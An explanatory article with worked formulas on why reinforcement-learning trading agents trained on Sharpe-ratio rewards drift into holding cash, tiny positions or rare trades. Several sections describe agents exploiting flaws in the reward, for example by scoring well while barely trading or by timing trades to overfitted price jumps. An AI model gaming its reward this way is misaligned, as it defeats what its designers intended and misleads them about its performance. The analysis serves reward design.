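# Why trading agents rewarded by the Sharpe ratio stop trading, and what the fixes do

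## The Sharpe ratio as a trading agent's reward

The Sharpe ratio measures the performance of an investment strategy. It is the strategy's average return above what cash would have earned, divided by how much that return varies. The economist William Sharpe published it in 1966 in a study of mutual funds, and it remains the most common measure of return relative to risk. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also used it to train trading agents, programs that learn by trial and error when to buy and sell. Some agents trained on the ratio, or on closely related measures, end up hardly trading.

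In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained agents on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. An agent could invest none, half or all of its capital in a coin. Its reward each hour was the return on its position minus trading costs, divided by the coin's recent volatility, with a deduction for being invested during a crash. One type of agent, which they call "rational", faced further penalties for volatility and frequent trading. On two of the coins, AAVE and SUI, the rational agent trained with the REINFORCE algorithm finished with all its money in cash.

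That agent may not have failed, although Aldridge and colleagues call the outcome degenerate and blame a strong volatility penalty. (A degenerate policy here is one that scores acceptably or well while doing almost none of the trading its designer wanted.) Hourly returns in their data were close to unpredictable over the full sample. AAVE's averaged about a thousandth of one per cent, with a standard deviation of just over one per cent, and SUI's average was slightly negative. An agent that can only buy, and cannot forecast returns, gives up very little by staying out of the market.

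But a rational agent trained with a different algorithm, DQN, did trade AAVE. REINFORCE also produced an active agent on the third coin, ETC, even though ETC lost three quarters of its value over the sample and so seems like the coin a buy-only agent should most have avoided. Some of this may be luck, because the pilot used only one training run per configuration. The reward also only resembles the Sharpe ratio, since it divides by the volatility of the coin rather than of the agent's own returns. Few experiments appear to change only the Sharpe reward, so much of the evidence on inactive agents doesn't isolate its effect.

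### How an agent learns to trade

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2023) describes a stock-trading agent that divides its money each day among the S&P 500 sector indices and cash.

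The *state* is what the agent observes before it decides, here its current holdings, the last 60 days of returns on each index and three indicators of market volatility. The *action* is a new set of portfolio weights. Position size, or exposure, matters most for inaction. It is the share of capital in risky assets, written *w*, which is 0 when the agent holds only cash and 1 when it has invested everything. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, here a neural network. An *episode* is one run through a stretch of market history, after which the simulation restarts. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network towards actions that led to higher total reward, usually discounted so that distant rewards count for less.

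The environment in such studies is normally a replay of past prices, which do not react to anything the agent does. Sood and colleagues replay the prices this way, update the account after each decision and give the agent its reward.

Trading agents differ widely in the actions their designers allow. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (Felizardo, Costa and colleagues, 2022) separates portfolio problems, where the agent sets a weight for each of several assets, from single-asset problems, where it chooses among long, neutral and short. A long position gains when the price rises. A short position, in which the trader borrows the asset and sells it, gains when the price falls. Some single-asset agents choose from only those three options, while others pick any value between fully short and fully long. The allowed actions determine which kinds of inaction an agent can fall into.

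### The ratio, with an example

A *return* is the percentage change in the account's value over a period. The *excess return* is the return minus what cash would have earned over the same period. *Volatility* is the standard deviation of returns, which measures how widely they vary around their average. The Sharpe ratio is the mean excess return divided by the standard deviation of the excess return.

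A hypothetical strategy returns 2.2%, −0.8%, 2.2% and −0.8% over four months in which cash earns 0.2% a month. Its excess returns over cash are 2%, −1%, 2% and −1%, which average 0.5%. Each is 1.5 percentage points from that average, so the standard deviation is 1.5% and the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or about 0.33. Analysts usually quote an annual figure, which they get by multiplying a monthly ratio by the square root of 12 or a daily ratio by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. The annual figure for this strategy is about 1.15.

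Suppose a second strategy has monthly excess returns of 7%, −5%, 7% and −5%. It makes 1% a month on average, twice as much as the first, but its standard deviation is 6%, so its monthly Sharpe ratio is only 0.17. Ranking by the Sharpe ratio therefore puts it below the first strategy, even though it is more profitable.

An account that holds only cash has an excess return of zero in every period, so the standard deviation of those returns is also zero. Its Sharpe ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and whoever writes the training code has to choose the reward for an agent that holds only cash.

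It is easy to omit the subtraction of the cash return when coding the Sharpe ratio. Sood and colleagues set the risk-free rate at roughly zero, reasoning that US Treasuries had recently paid about that. Théate and Ernst (2020), in *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*, also treat it as negligible. This does little harm while interest rates are near zero, but when cash pays substantial interest, an agent whose reward omits the subtraction is credited with a steady, almost riskless return for holding cash.

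### Why not simply reward profit?

Profit alone is the right reward for a trader who is indifferent to risk, but most investors care about it. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2019) compares a reward based on log returns, which tracks only profit, with one based on the Sharpe ratio, and warns that agents trained on the profit-only reward are likely to be highly volatile. Sood and colleagues add that the ratio is practical because it balances return against risk without requiring the designer to specify a minimum return or a maximum tolerable risk.

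Some evidence suggests that rewarding an agent by the Sharpe ratio can even increase its profit. In *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent*, Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2022) describe a comparison on Bitcoin by Lucarelli and Borrotti, in which an agent rewarded by the Sharpe ratio made more money than agents rewarded by profit. They also point out that the comparison does not appear to include exchange fees or funding charges, which is a serious gap when the question is how much an agent should trade.

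*Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2024) explains that the Sharpe ratio describes a finished track record. But a learning agent needs a reward after every step, and the ratio can't be split into daily pieces that add up to the whole, because each day's contribution depends on the other days.

In *Performance functions and reinforcement learning for trading systems and portfolios* (1998), Moody, Wu, Liao and Saffell proposed the differential Sharpe ratio as a way around this. The method keeps a running estimate of the Sharpe ratio, calculated from an average of the agent's returns and an average of its squared returns, both of which give more weight to recent results. The reward for each step is approximately how much the latest return changes that estimate, scaled by the rate at which old results fade. The same return can therefore earn a different reward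 depending on the returns before it. Sood and colleagues set the fading rate so that the averages reflect about one trading year of returns.

*Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, which appeared the same year, reported an early full-scale trial. Moody and Saffell trained a system on monthly data to switch between the S&P 500 and US Treasury bills, using 84 economic and financial series as inputs. They tested it on the 25 years from 1970 to 1994 with a trading cost of 0.5%. They trained 30 copies and traded on their combined vote, which achieved an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83, against 0.34 for buying and holding the index. A system based on Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, traded much more often and reached 0.63.

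One of the first systems trained on this reward did trade, with good results. This is limited evidence about inaction, because Moody and Saffell gave their trader positions of one constant size, so it could not shrink them towards zero. They also included Treasury bill interest in the returns used to calculate the training ratio, but subtracted the bill rate when they reported the test results.

Moody and Saffell extended this work in *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement* (2001), which Sood and colleagues cite among their evidence that the differential ratio produces more consistent returns than maximising profit does. The differential ratio has been the usual form of Sharpe reward since. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers an alternative that trains on the exact ratio, but predicts a consistent advantage only if researchers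 first solve overfitting, in which an agent memorises past prices and does worse on new ones.

### Flat, tiny or rarely trading

People describe quite different agents as having "stopped trading", and the differences matter for any diagnosis.

A *flat* agent holds only cash, as the AAVE and SUI agents did in the end. When an agent can sell short, zero net exposure doesn't prove that it is flat. Net exposure is long positions minus short ones, so an account that is 50% long and 50% short has a net exposure of zero but still carries substantial risk. Gross exposure adds the two, so it is 100% for that account and zero only for an agent with no risky positions.

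An agent can be flat part of the time without having a degenerate policy that ends up flat for good. The Bitcoin agent that Borrageiro and colleagues built had a median daily position of zero, yet it returned just under 350% over a test of less than five years. A rule in their system closed the position whenever the expected net reward turned negative, and on at least a quarter of the days the agent was close to fully invested. Its reward was a risk-adjusted measure other than the Sharpe ratio.

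An agent with *tiny positions* is always in the market and may trade every day, so its trading log can look busy even though the owner earns almost nothing beyond interest. If *w* is 1%, a stock that rises by 10% adds only 0.1% to the account. An agent can behave this way only if its action space allows small positions, as continuous weights do. The cryptocurrency agents could not, because their smallest position was half their capital.

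The remaining behaviour is *trading rarely while invested*. Théate and Ernst trained an agent to trade individual stocks and index funds, with a cost of 0.1% per trade. On the funds that track the S&P 500, the Dow Jones and the NASDAQ 100, its Sharpe ratios matched those of buy-and-hold to three decimal places (0.834, 0.684 and 0.845), so it probably bought at the start and held. Théate and Ernst think their agent learns to become passive when active trading gets too uncertain. A Sharpe reward can't have caused this passivity, because the agent's reward was the daily return. The agent also couldn't go flat, because its only options were long and short. An agent that stays invested like this carries the full risk of the market.

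The action label "hold" also causes confusion. In most trading simulations it means keeping the current position, so an agent that always picks it stays in cash if it began in cash and stays invested if it began invested. *A Three-Phase Foundation Model for Tax-Aware Personalized Portfolio Management* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes two separate problems of this sort that arose during the development of one system. Early policies drifted into cash, and one component chose "hold" for every stock, which blocked all trades.

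Average gross exposure and turnover (the amount traded relative to the size of the account) distinguish these cases. Both are zero for an agent that never holds a position. An agent that takes tiny positions has very low exposure, even if it trades often, while one that buys and holds has high exposure and almost no turnover.

### What a trade costs

A trade makes money on average only if its *edge*, the expected gain before costs, exceeds the cost of carrying it out. There are three kinds of costs, and they affect large and small trades differently.

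A *fixed* cost is the same whatever the size of the trade, so it is a larger share of a small trade. A charge of $5 per order is 5% of a $100 trade and 0.05% of a $10,000 trade.

A *proportional* cost takes the same percentage of every trade. Exchange fees are often proportional, and the spread works the same way for modest orders. The spread is the gap between the lowest price at which anyone will sell and the highest at which anyone will buy. Borrageiro and colleagues charge their agent half the spread plus a fee of 0.05% on each trade. They criticise the common assumption that the spread is constant, since real spreads change with the time of day.

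*Market impact* is the adverse price move that a trade itself causes, and it grows with the size of the trade. In a sample order book from Théate and Ernst, sellers offer 500 shares at 105, 1,500 at 106 and 3,000 at 107, while the highest bid is 95, so the midpoint is 100. Someone who buys 500 shares pays 105 each, five more than the midpoint. Someone who buys all 5,000 pays 106.50 on average, because the order also takes the shares offered at 106 and 107, and the extra 1.50 per share is market impact.

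Simulations tend to include proportional trading costs and leave out other costs. Sood and colleagues assume that trading is free. Théate and Ernst combine all trading costs into a single percentage, and they note that replaying old prices is realistic only while the agent's orders are small relative to the market. Aldridge and colleagues charge a proportional cost but don't model price impact, so price impact can't explain why their agent got out of AAVE.

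### Rival explanations

An agent may stop trading for any of three reasons. Small positions and few trades may give a Sharpe ratio at least as high as the active trading the designer intended. Inaction may be correct, because no available trade is expected to earn enough to cover its costs and justify its risk. Or the agent may have failed to learn during training that a more active policy would earn a higher reward.

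## First explanation: the ratio itself favours small positions and few trades

Suppose an agent can hold cash and one risky asset, and keeps a constant share *w* of its capital in the asset. The asset has a mean daily excess return of *m* and a daily volatility of *s*. In the worked examples below, *m* is 0.03% and *s* is 1%, so an agent that invests everything earns about 7.6% a year more than cash, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.48. The examples calculate how the score changes when the agent invests less or trades less often. They are not results from trained agents.

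### Position size cancels out

An agent that invests half its capital halves its mean excess return, but it also halves its volatility. At any size, the mean is *wm* and the standard deviation is *ws*, so for every positive *w* the Sharpe ratio is

*wm* / *ws* = *m* / *s*

An agent with 1% of its capital in the asset therefore gets the same 0.48 as one that is fully invested, although it beats cash by less than 0.08% a year. Multiplying every position by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged, a property called scale invariance. This also holds for agents that own many assets or change their positions from day to day. They can raise their score by moving money from worse prospects to better ones, but not by investing more overall.

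Scale invariance is useful for comparing funds. Sharpe's *Mutual Fund Performance Measurement* derives it and treats the amount to invest as a separate decision that depends on the investor's tolerance for risk. A trading agent decides both what to hold and how much to invest, but its reward covers only the first decision, so even a perfect optimiser would get no guidance on size. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) points out that no single portfolio has the highest ratio, because an investor can reach the maximum at any positive mean excess return.

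The direction of a position does affect its score. *Portfolios of Two Assets* shows that volatility depends on a position's absolute size, so any short position in the example asset scores −0.48 and any long position scores 0.48. Changing the size without changing direction doesn't raise the reward, so the size the agent ends up with may depend on things nobody intended as incentives, such as the network's starting values or noise in the price history.

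The ratio is undefined at *w* = 0. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) excludes policies with zero variance from the comparison. Designers who let an agent hold only cash often add a small constant to the denominator instead. Scale invariance can therefore explain why an agent accepts tiny positions, but whether it prefers to hold no position depends on how the code handles zero variance.

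This explanation can't account for the cryptocurrency agent that sold all its AAVE, because Aldridge and colleagues divided returns by the coin's volatility, which does not fall when the agent invests less. Doubling all the agent's positions would double both its expected return and its trading costs, and so double that part of its reward. Position size therefore affected the reward in a way it would not under a true Sharpe ratio.

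### When interest on cash counts as return

Under the assumptions so far, position size does not affect the ratio. If the simulated account earns interest and the designer forgets to subtract it from the returns, smaller positions have a higher ratio.

Let cash pay *c* per day. The uninvested share of the account earns (1 − *w*)*c*, and the invested share earns *w*(*c* + *m*), because *m* is the asset's return over and above cash. Together they make *c* + *wm*. The interest is steady, so the standard deviation is still *ws*, and the score becomes

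(*c* + *wm*) / *ws* = *m* / *s* + *c* / *ws*

The first term is the ordinary Sharpe ratio. The second is a bonus that doubles every time the agent halves its position, so the score grows without limit as *w* approaches zero. With cash paying 4% a year, or about 0.016% per trading day, the worked example gives these annual figures:

| Share invested | Return, before compounding | Ratio with interest counted | Ratio of excess returns |
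|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.6% | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 7.8% | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 4.8% | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 4.1% | 25.7 | 0.48 |

An agent trained on the third column should shrink its position as far as its designer allows. Even if the asset lost 0.03% a day relative to cash, a 1% position would score 24.7, because nearly all of the score comes from interest. In practice, the score would stop rising once the small variation in interest rates dominated the denominator.

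Formulas that don't subtract interest are easy to find. *Time your hedge with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines its Sharpe reward as annualised return over annualised volatility, and *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) defines the ratio as average return over volatility. This does no harm if idle cash earns nothing in the simulation, because there is no interest to subtract. Moody and Saffell's early system did include interest in its training ratio, but the trader could not exploit it because its position size was constant.

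Subtracting the interest rate from the account's return in every period corrects this. That leaves *c* + *wm* − *c* = *wm*, so the ratio is again *m*/*s* at every position size. *AlphaStock* (2019), which trains a stock-picking system on the Sharpe ratio, includes a similar subtraction in its objective. For decision problems in general, Ma and colleagues subtract the highest average reward that any policy can earn without variance. An agent then gets no credit for a return it could have earned without risk.

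The rate subtracted has to match the interest the account earns on its cash. StockTrak's *How is the Sharpe Ratio calculated?* describes a trading simulation that ranks participants by Sharpe ratio and subtracts the rate their cash earns, 3% a year in most sessions. If a designer subtracts 4% when the account's cash earns nothing, the bias reverses and would push an agent into the market. In the worked example, the fully invested agent still scores 0.48, but an agent with 10% invested scores −1.8. A strategy that pays for its long positions entirely by selling short needs no subtraction, as Goetzmann and colleagues explain, because its return is already the difference between two investments.

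After interest rates rose, the trading platform QuantConnect began using actual US Federal Reserve rates in its performance statistics and acknowledged that its earlier Sharpe ratios had been too high. Those ratios were used to judge finished strategies. The same error in training would also change which strategy the agent learned.

### Which trading costs favour small positions

Some trading costs also make the ratio favour small positions. For simplicity, suppose the agent buys its position every morning and sells it every evening, paying the same cost each day. This lowers the mean return but leaves the standard deviation at *ws*.

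A proportional cost takes a fraction *q* of the position. The mean becomes *wm* − *wq* and the ratio becomes (*m* − *q*)/*s*, which doesn't depend on position size. These costs discourage frequent trading, but they lower the ratio by the same amount for small and large trades.

A fixed cost takes the same amount *f* from the account whatever the size of the position. The ratio is then *m*/*s* − *f*/(*ws*), which rises with *w*, so larger positions score better.

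Market impact has the opposite effect. If the price moves against the agent in proportion to the size of its trade, the total cost grows with the square of the size, because the agent pays a worse price on more units. With a cost of *kw*² each day, the ratio is

(*wm* − *kw*²) / *ws* = (*m* − *kw*) / *s*

This ratio is highest as *w* approaches zero. The next table compares the three costs for the same asset. The proportional cost is 0.01% of the position per day. The fixed cost is 0.001% of the account per day, or $1 on a $100,000 account. Impact costs a fully invested agent 0.02% of the account per day and a half-invested agent a quarter of that.

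| Share invested | No costs | Proportional | Fixed | Market impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.32 | −1.11 | 0.47 |

With market impact, a trader who cared only about profit would invest 75% of the capital in this example and accept a ratio of 0.24. An agent rewarded by the ratio would keep shrinking its position, but this could not raise the ratio above 0.48. With uncorrected interest, the ratio has no such limit. Impact also depends on the amount of money relative to the market, so it is close to zero for a small account that trades a large index fund, and it cannot affect agents in the many simulations that leave it out.

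Work on real strategies supports the general pattern. Thesmar and Landier's *The Capacity of Trading Strategies* uses a theoretical model to show that the Sharpe ratio a trader achieves declines as the portfolio grows, and declines more slowly if the stocks are liquid or the trading signal is slow to fade. Concretum Group, a research firm, estimated the costs of a strategy whose ratio before costs was just above 1. Larger accounts lost more of that ratio to market impact, but fees took a disproportionate share in accounts below about $20,000.

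A trader who faces both fixed costs and impact therefore has a best size in between. Combining the two in the worked example gives a ratio of (*m* − *kw* − *f*/*w*)/*s*, which peaks where *kw* equals *f*/*w*, with about 22% of the capital invested. This is well below the 75% that would earn the most money, but still far from zero.

A designer can introduce a similar bias without modelling market impact, by calculating the ratio from log returns. Volatility lowers the average log return by roughly *w*²*s*²/2, which has the same form as an impact cost. In the example, a fully invested agent would score about 0.40, and an agent with a very small position would score close to 0.48. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* divides by the standard deviation of simple returns, and a ratio calculated entirely from simple returns doesn't have this bias.

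### How a few winning trades earn a high ratio

An agent can also get a respectable score while staying out of the market almost all year. Suppose it makes one trade in 252 days, gains *g*, and has an excess return of zero on the other 251. Its mean daily return is *g*/252 and its standard deviation is very nearly *g*/√252. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives 1/√252, and multiplying by √252 to annualise gives 1.0. The gain cancels out, so a trade that made 0.01% scores the same as one that made 10%.

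With *n* equal winning trades and no losing ones, the annual ratio is √252 × √(*n*/(252 − *n*)), which is close to √*n* when *n* is small. Ten such trades give a ratio of 3.2. If each added 0.01% to the account, the agent would make 0.1% in the year, but its ratio would be more than six times that of the fully invested agent, which made 7.6%.

If an agent has made ten trades that each gained 1%, an eleventh 1% gain would raise its ratio from 3.2 to 3.4, so the formula doesn't reward it for stopping at ten. But a gain much larger than the others can lower the ratio. If the eleventh trade made 10% instead, it would double the year's profit but cut the ratio from 3.2 to 1.9. An agent that can only take a trade in full or leave it would get a higher ratio by leaving this one. An agent that can choose its position size would take it at a tenth of the size.

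Goetzmann and colleagues show how severe this penalty can be. They imagine analysts who always know which firms in their industry will beat the others over the coming year, and who buy the better half and short the worse half. Using US stock data from 1981 to 1999, they find that a fund dividing its money equally among such analysts would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26. The strategy could not lose, but its gains varied from year to year, and that variation counts as risk in the ratio. They conclude that a manager can usually improve the ratio by giving up the highest returns.

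Skipping trades at random lowers the true ratio. Suppose every day offers an equally good trade, with the same *m* and *s*, and the agent takes a random fraction *p* of them. Its mean return falls to *pm*, but its standard deviation falls only to about √*p* × *s*, so its ratio is about √*p* × *m*/*s*. An agent that trades on one day in four has a ratio of 0.24 instead of 0.48. Skipping trades improves the true ratio only when the agent can tell which ones to skip, or when the weaker ones don't cover their costs.

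Any Sharpe ratio measured from past returns contains sampling error because, as Lo (2002) stresses in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, nobody knows a strategy's true mean and volatility. For returns that roughly follow a bell curve, *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives the standard error as approximately √((1 + *S*²/2)/*n*), where *S* is the ratio per period and *n* is the number of periods. With one year of daily returns, the standard error of the annual ratio is about 1.0, so a measured ratio of 1.0 is only one standard error above zero. Distinguishing a true annual ratio of 0.48 from zero at the usual 5% level would take about 17 years of data.

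That formula is unreliable for an agent with a handful of trades, because a series of 251 zeros and one gain is far from normally distributed. The flat days add to the number of observations but contain no information about whether the agent can pick trades. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) tabulates how many trades, as well as how much time, a strategy needs before a given ratio is statistically significant.

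Ten wins out of ten can be weak evidence of skill, because training tries many policies and keeps those that score well. An agent that guesses at random on even bets has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect record, but among 1,000 independent guessing policies, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 62%. An agent can also overfit by memorising a few profitable dates in the price history it trains on.

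A short record can also hide rare losses. A trade with a 95% chance of gaining 1% and a 5% chance of losing 25% loses 0.3% on average. Yet ten such trades in a row will all win about 60% of the time, giving a ratio of 3.2. Goetzmann and colleagues describe a real case, the hedge fund Integral Investment Management, which boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. Part of its method seems to have been selling other investors insurance against large falls in US stocks, which brings in steady income until a large fall comes. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

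### Evidence from trained agents

The algebra shows what a perfect optimiser would do, but trained agents don't necessarily do the same. *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that agents with a reward based on the Sharpe ratio were generally no more risk-averse than Extra-Trees, a decision-tree method that ignored volatility during training. Early attempts to train DQN agents on profit had performed poorly, and the first promising results came after the Sharpe ratio was added to the reward. The paper's explanation is that dividing by volatility put the rewards on a consistent scale, which made learning easier.

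This was not a controlled test of inactivity, because Extra-Trees differs from the agents in much more than its treatment of risk, and the comparison with profit comes from preliminary attempts. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a Sharpe reward generally makes agents trade cautiously.

Some agents in *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023) nearly stopped trading, but their reward subtracted a risk penalty from return instead of dividing return by volatility. Such a penalty can directly encourage smaller positions, and the agents hardly participated in the market when its coefficient exceeded 0.1. The highest average Sharpe ratio came at a coefficient of 0.01, so the nearly inactive agents did not have the best ratio in this experiment.

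The derivations in this section apply most directly to agents trained on the exact Sharpe ratio of a whole track record, as *Recursive Reward Aggregation* and *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* propose. The second paper compared agents trading the same 11 sector indices. Those trained on the exact ratio did significantly better in the training years than those trained on the differential Sharpe ratio, so the two rewards are not interchangeable. Under the differential ratio, an agent's reward for a flat day also depends on its earlier results.

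## How past results change what the agent earns by staying out

The exact formula for the differential Sharpe ratio shows how an agent's record changes its reward for a flat day. The worked examples in this section follow from the formulas and are not results from trained agents.

### The reward for a flat day

The method's two running averages are *A*, of the agent's excess returns, and *B*, of their squares. After a return *R*, each average moves a small fraction of the way towards the latest value:

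new *A* = *A* + *η*Δ*A*, where Δ*A* = *R* − *A*

new *B* = *B* + *η*Δ*B*, where Δ*B* = *R*² − *B*

The fraction *η* (eta) is the adaptation rate, about 1/252 for the one-year averages that Sood and colleagues use. The variance of the returns is *B* − *A*², so the running Sharpe ratio *S* is *A*/√(*B* − *A*²). The reward is the rate at which *S* starts to change as *η* rises from zero:

*D* = (*B*Δ*A* − ½*A*Δ*B*) / (*B* − *A*²)^(3/2)

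The first term in the numerator is positive when the return beats the running average. If *A* is positive, the second term lowers the reward for unusually large moves in either direction. As Borrageiro and colleagues point out, a gain larger than *B*/*A* is rewarded less than a gain of exactly that size. For an agent with a daily volatility of 1% and a running Sharpe ratio of 0.1, that threshold is a one-day gain of 10.1%, which an index fund almost never makes.

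On a flat day *R* is zero, so Δ*A* is −*A* and Δ*B* is −*B*. The numerator becomes −*AB* + ½*AB*, or −½*AB*. Written in terms of the running ratio, the reward is

*D* = −½*S*(1 + *S*²)

A day out of the market has a return of zero, which pulls the agent's average return towards zero. The agent's reward for that day is therefore positive if its past returns average below zero and negative if they average above it. The reward is about +0.05 when the running daily Sharpe ratio is −0.1, and about −0.05 when the ratio is +0.1 (about 1.6 annualized).

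The agent gains by stopping if it would earn less by trading. The next table gives the average reward for one day.

| What the agent does | Running ratio −0.1 | Running ratio +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Trades with the same mean and volatility as before | 0 | 0 |
| Trades with the same volatility but zero mean | +0.10 | −0.10 |

An agent that carries on as before earns no reward on average, because its returns leave *A* and *B* unchanged. A losing agent therefore does better by stopping than by continuing to lose at the old rate. It would earn even more from a gamble with no expected profit, because when the average return is negative, extra volatility raises the reward by bringing the Sharpe ratio closer to zero.

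At full position size, the losing agent does better by stopping only if it expects to lose at more than about half its past rate. A winning agent does better by stopping if its expected gain falls below about half its past rate. If it can choose its position size, it should shrink the position and keep trading while it has any edge. The reward for a flat day can therefore explain why an agent abandons a strategy that loses heavily, but it doesn't give every agent with a losing record a reason to stop.

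The reward for staying out also gradually runs out, because *S* rises towards zero as the old losses count for less. With *η* = 0.01, an agent that starts with *S* at −0.1 and never trades again earns a total reward of about 10, most of it in the first year or two.

### Waiting inflates the next reward

Each flat day multiplies both *A* and *B* by 1 − *η*. After *n* flat days, the running volatility, which is close to the square root of *B*, is about (1 − *η*)^(*n*/2) times its starting value. The formula in effect divides the next return by this volatility, so the reward for a given gain and the penalty for a given loss both grow by a factor of about (1 − *η*)^(−*n*/2). With *η* = 0.01 and 500 flat days, that factor is roughly 12.

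Suppose an agent has a running ratio of 0.1 and a daily volatility of 1%. It holds no position for a while, then gains 1% in a day. Multiplying the reward by *η* gives the change in the running ratio that the reward is supposed to represent.

| Flat days before the gain | Reward for the gain | Implied change in ratio | True change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
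| 500 | 11.7 | 0.117 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 144 | 1.44 | 0.100 |

The last two columns agree at first and then diverge because the reward is a first-order approximation, which is accurate only when one return changes the averages slightly. After a long flat spell, *A* and *B* are so small that a single return dominates both. A 1% gain then raises both the average return and the volatility that the average is divided by. Starting from almost nothing, one gain of any size can lift the true ratio to only about √*η*, or 0.1 here. The approximation has no such limit because it divides by the old, tiny volatility, unless the code sets a minimum volatility.

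Because of this error, waiting can earn the agent a net reward. In the example, the 500 flat days subtract about 9.2 from the agent's reward, and the gain that follows adds 11.7. The total is 2.5, although the agent's running ratio has fallen from 0.100 to 0.083. If the reward had equalled the exact change in the ratio, the total would have been negative.

However, the agent needs to be very sure of the trade. A 1% loss after the same wait would reduce its reward by 12.9, so a trade that will either gain or lose 1% has to succeed about 90% of the time to make up for the reward lost by waiting. An agent that resumes its old trading with the same edge roughly regains the reward it lost by waiting, because the inflated rewards bring its running ratio back to where it began. An agent with a running ratio near zero loses less by waiting, and one with a negative ratio earns rewards while it waits.

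Few traders can be 90% sure of a price move, but an agent that has overfitted to its price history may have learned the date of a large jump. The differential ratio then gives it an incentive to skip ordinary trades before the jump.

The agent must also value later rewards almost as highly as immediate ones, because with *η* at 1/252, one more flat day raises the next reward by only about 0.2%. Sood and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9, which makes a reward one day later worth 10% less, so their agents could not gain from waiting. Moody and Saffell's recurrent system could not learn to wait for a larger reward either. It trained only on immediate rewards and treated the previous values of *A* and *B* as constants, so its training did not connect a flat day with a larger reward later.

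### The first days of an episode

Sood and colleagues start both averages at zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero until the agent makes its first gain or loss. If the code substitutes a reward of zero, an agent that never trades earns zero for the whole episode.

The first return sets the running ratio to √(*η*/(1 − *η*)) if it is a gain and to minus that amount if it is a loss, regardless of the return's size. With *η* = 1/252, the annual ratio is 1.0 or −1.0 after one day of trading.

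After a first-day gain of 1%, the reward on the second day is about 8 for another 1% gain, about −24 for a 1% loss, and only −0.03 for staying flat. A second bet of the same size has to win about three times in four to be worth making, so an agent that starts with a win has good reason to stay out or trade much smaller. After a first-day loss, the reward is 24 for a gain and −8 for a loss, so even a coin toss has an average reward of 8.

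These rewards are many times larger than those the agent receives after its averages settle. If the designer resets *A* and *B* at the start of every episode, the distortion recurs each time. Calculating the starting averages from earlier returns would avoid this.

### Cutting exposure after a lucky start

Some designers calculate one Sharpe ratio over the whole episode, which avoids the approximation. Past results still matter because the final score combines the agent's past and future returns.

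Suppose an agent makes 0.1% a day on average in the first half of a year, with a daily volatility of 1%. In the second half, its average return at full size falls to 0.02% a day, with the same volatility. The table shows the whole year's result for different position sizes in the second half.

| Share invested in second half | Return for the year, before compounding | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
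| 100% | 15.1% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 13.9% | 1.10 |
| 20% | 13.1% | 1.14 |
| 0% | 12.6% | 1.12 |

The agent maximises its score by cutting its position to a fifth, which gives up two percentage points of profit. At full size, the second half adds a lot of volatility to the record and little return. Holding no position scores slightly worse than holding the small one but much better than staying fully invested. If the agent could invest only none, half or all of its capital, it would score best by investing none, even though every day in the second half has a positive expected return.

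In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann and colleagues derive the best exposure for a manager who already has a track record. Let *S*ₚ be the ratio so far and *S*ᶠ the ratio the manager expects from now on, both per period. If the past average return is positive, the manager should aim for

future mean = past mean × (1 + 1/*S*ₚ²) / (1 + 1/*S*ᶠ²)

In the example, with a past ratio of 0.1 and a future ratio of 0.02, the formula gives a mean of about 0.004% a day, a fifth of what the agent would earn at full size. On a single day, the differential ratio also leads an agent with a running ratio of 0.1 to take a position a fifth of full size.

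Goetzmann and colleagues stress that even a manager with an excellent record should not stop earning excess returns altogether. Stopping would lower the average return and usually raise the variance, since a string of zeros differs from the earlier gains. A manager who expects to match the past ratio should keep the same average return. The record affects only how much to invest, because the best strategy is always the one with the highest available Sharpe ratio.

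If the average return so far is negative, the advice reverses, and their formula for the whole-period ratio favours as much borrowing and risk as possible. Suppose the agent in the example had lost 0.1% a day in the first half. Stopping would leave it with an annual ratio of −1.12, while trading at full size with no edge would bring the ratio to −0.79. Even a strategy that lost 0.02% a day in the second half would give −0.95. A whole-episode Sharpe ratio can therefore make an agent too timid after a lucky start and reckless after an unlucky one. The same economists, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), observe in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* that judging an agent by any measure creates an incentive to game it, and they characterise a measure that resists manipulation.

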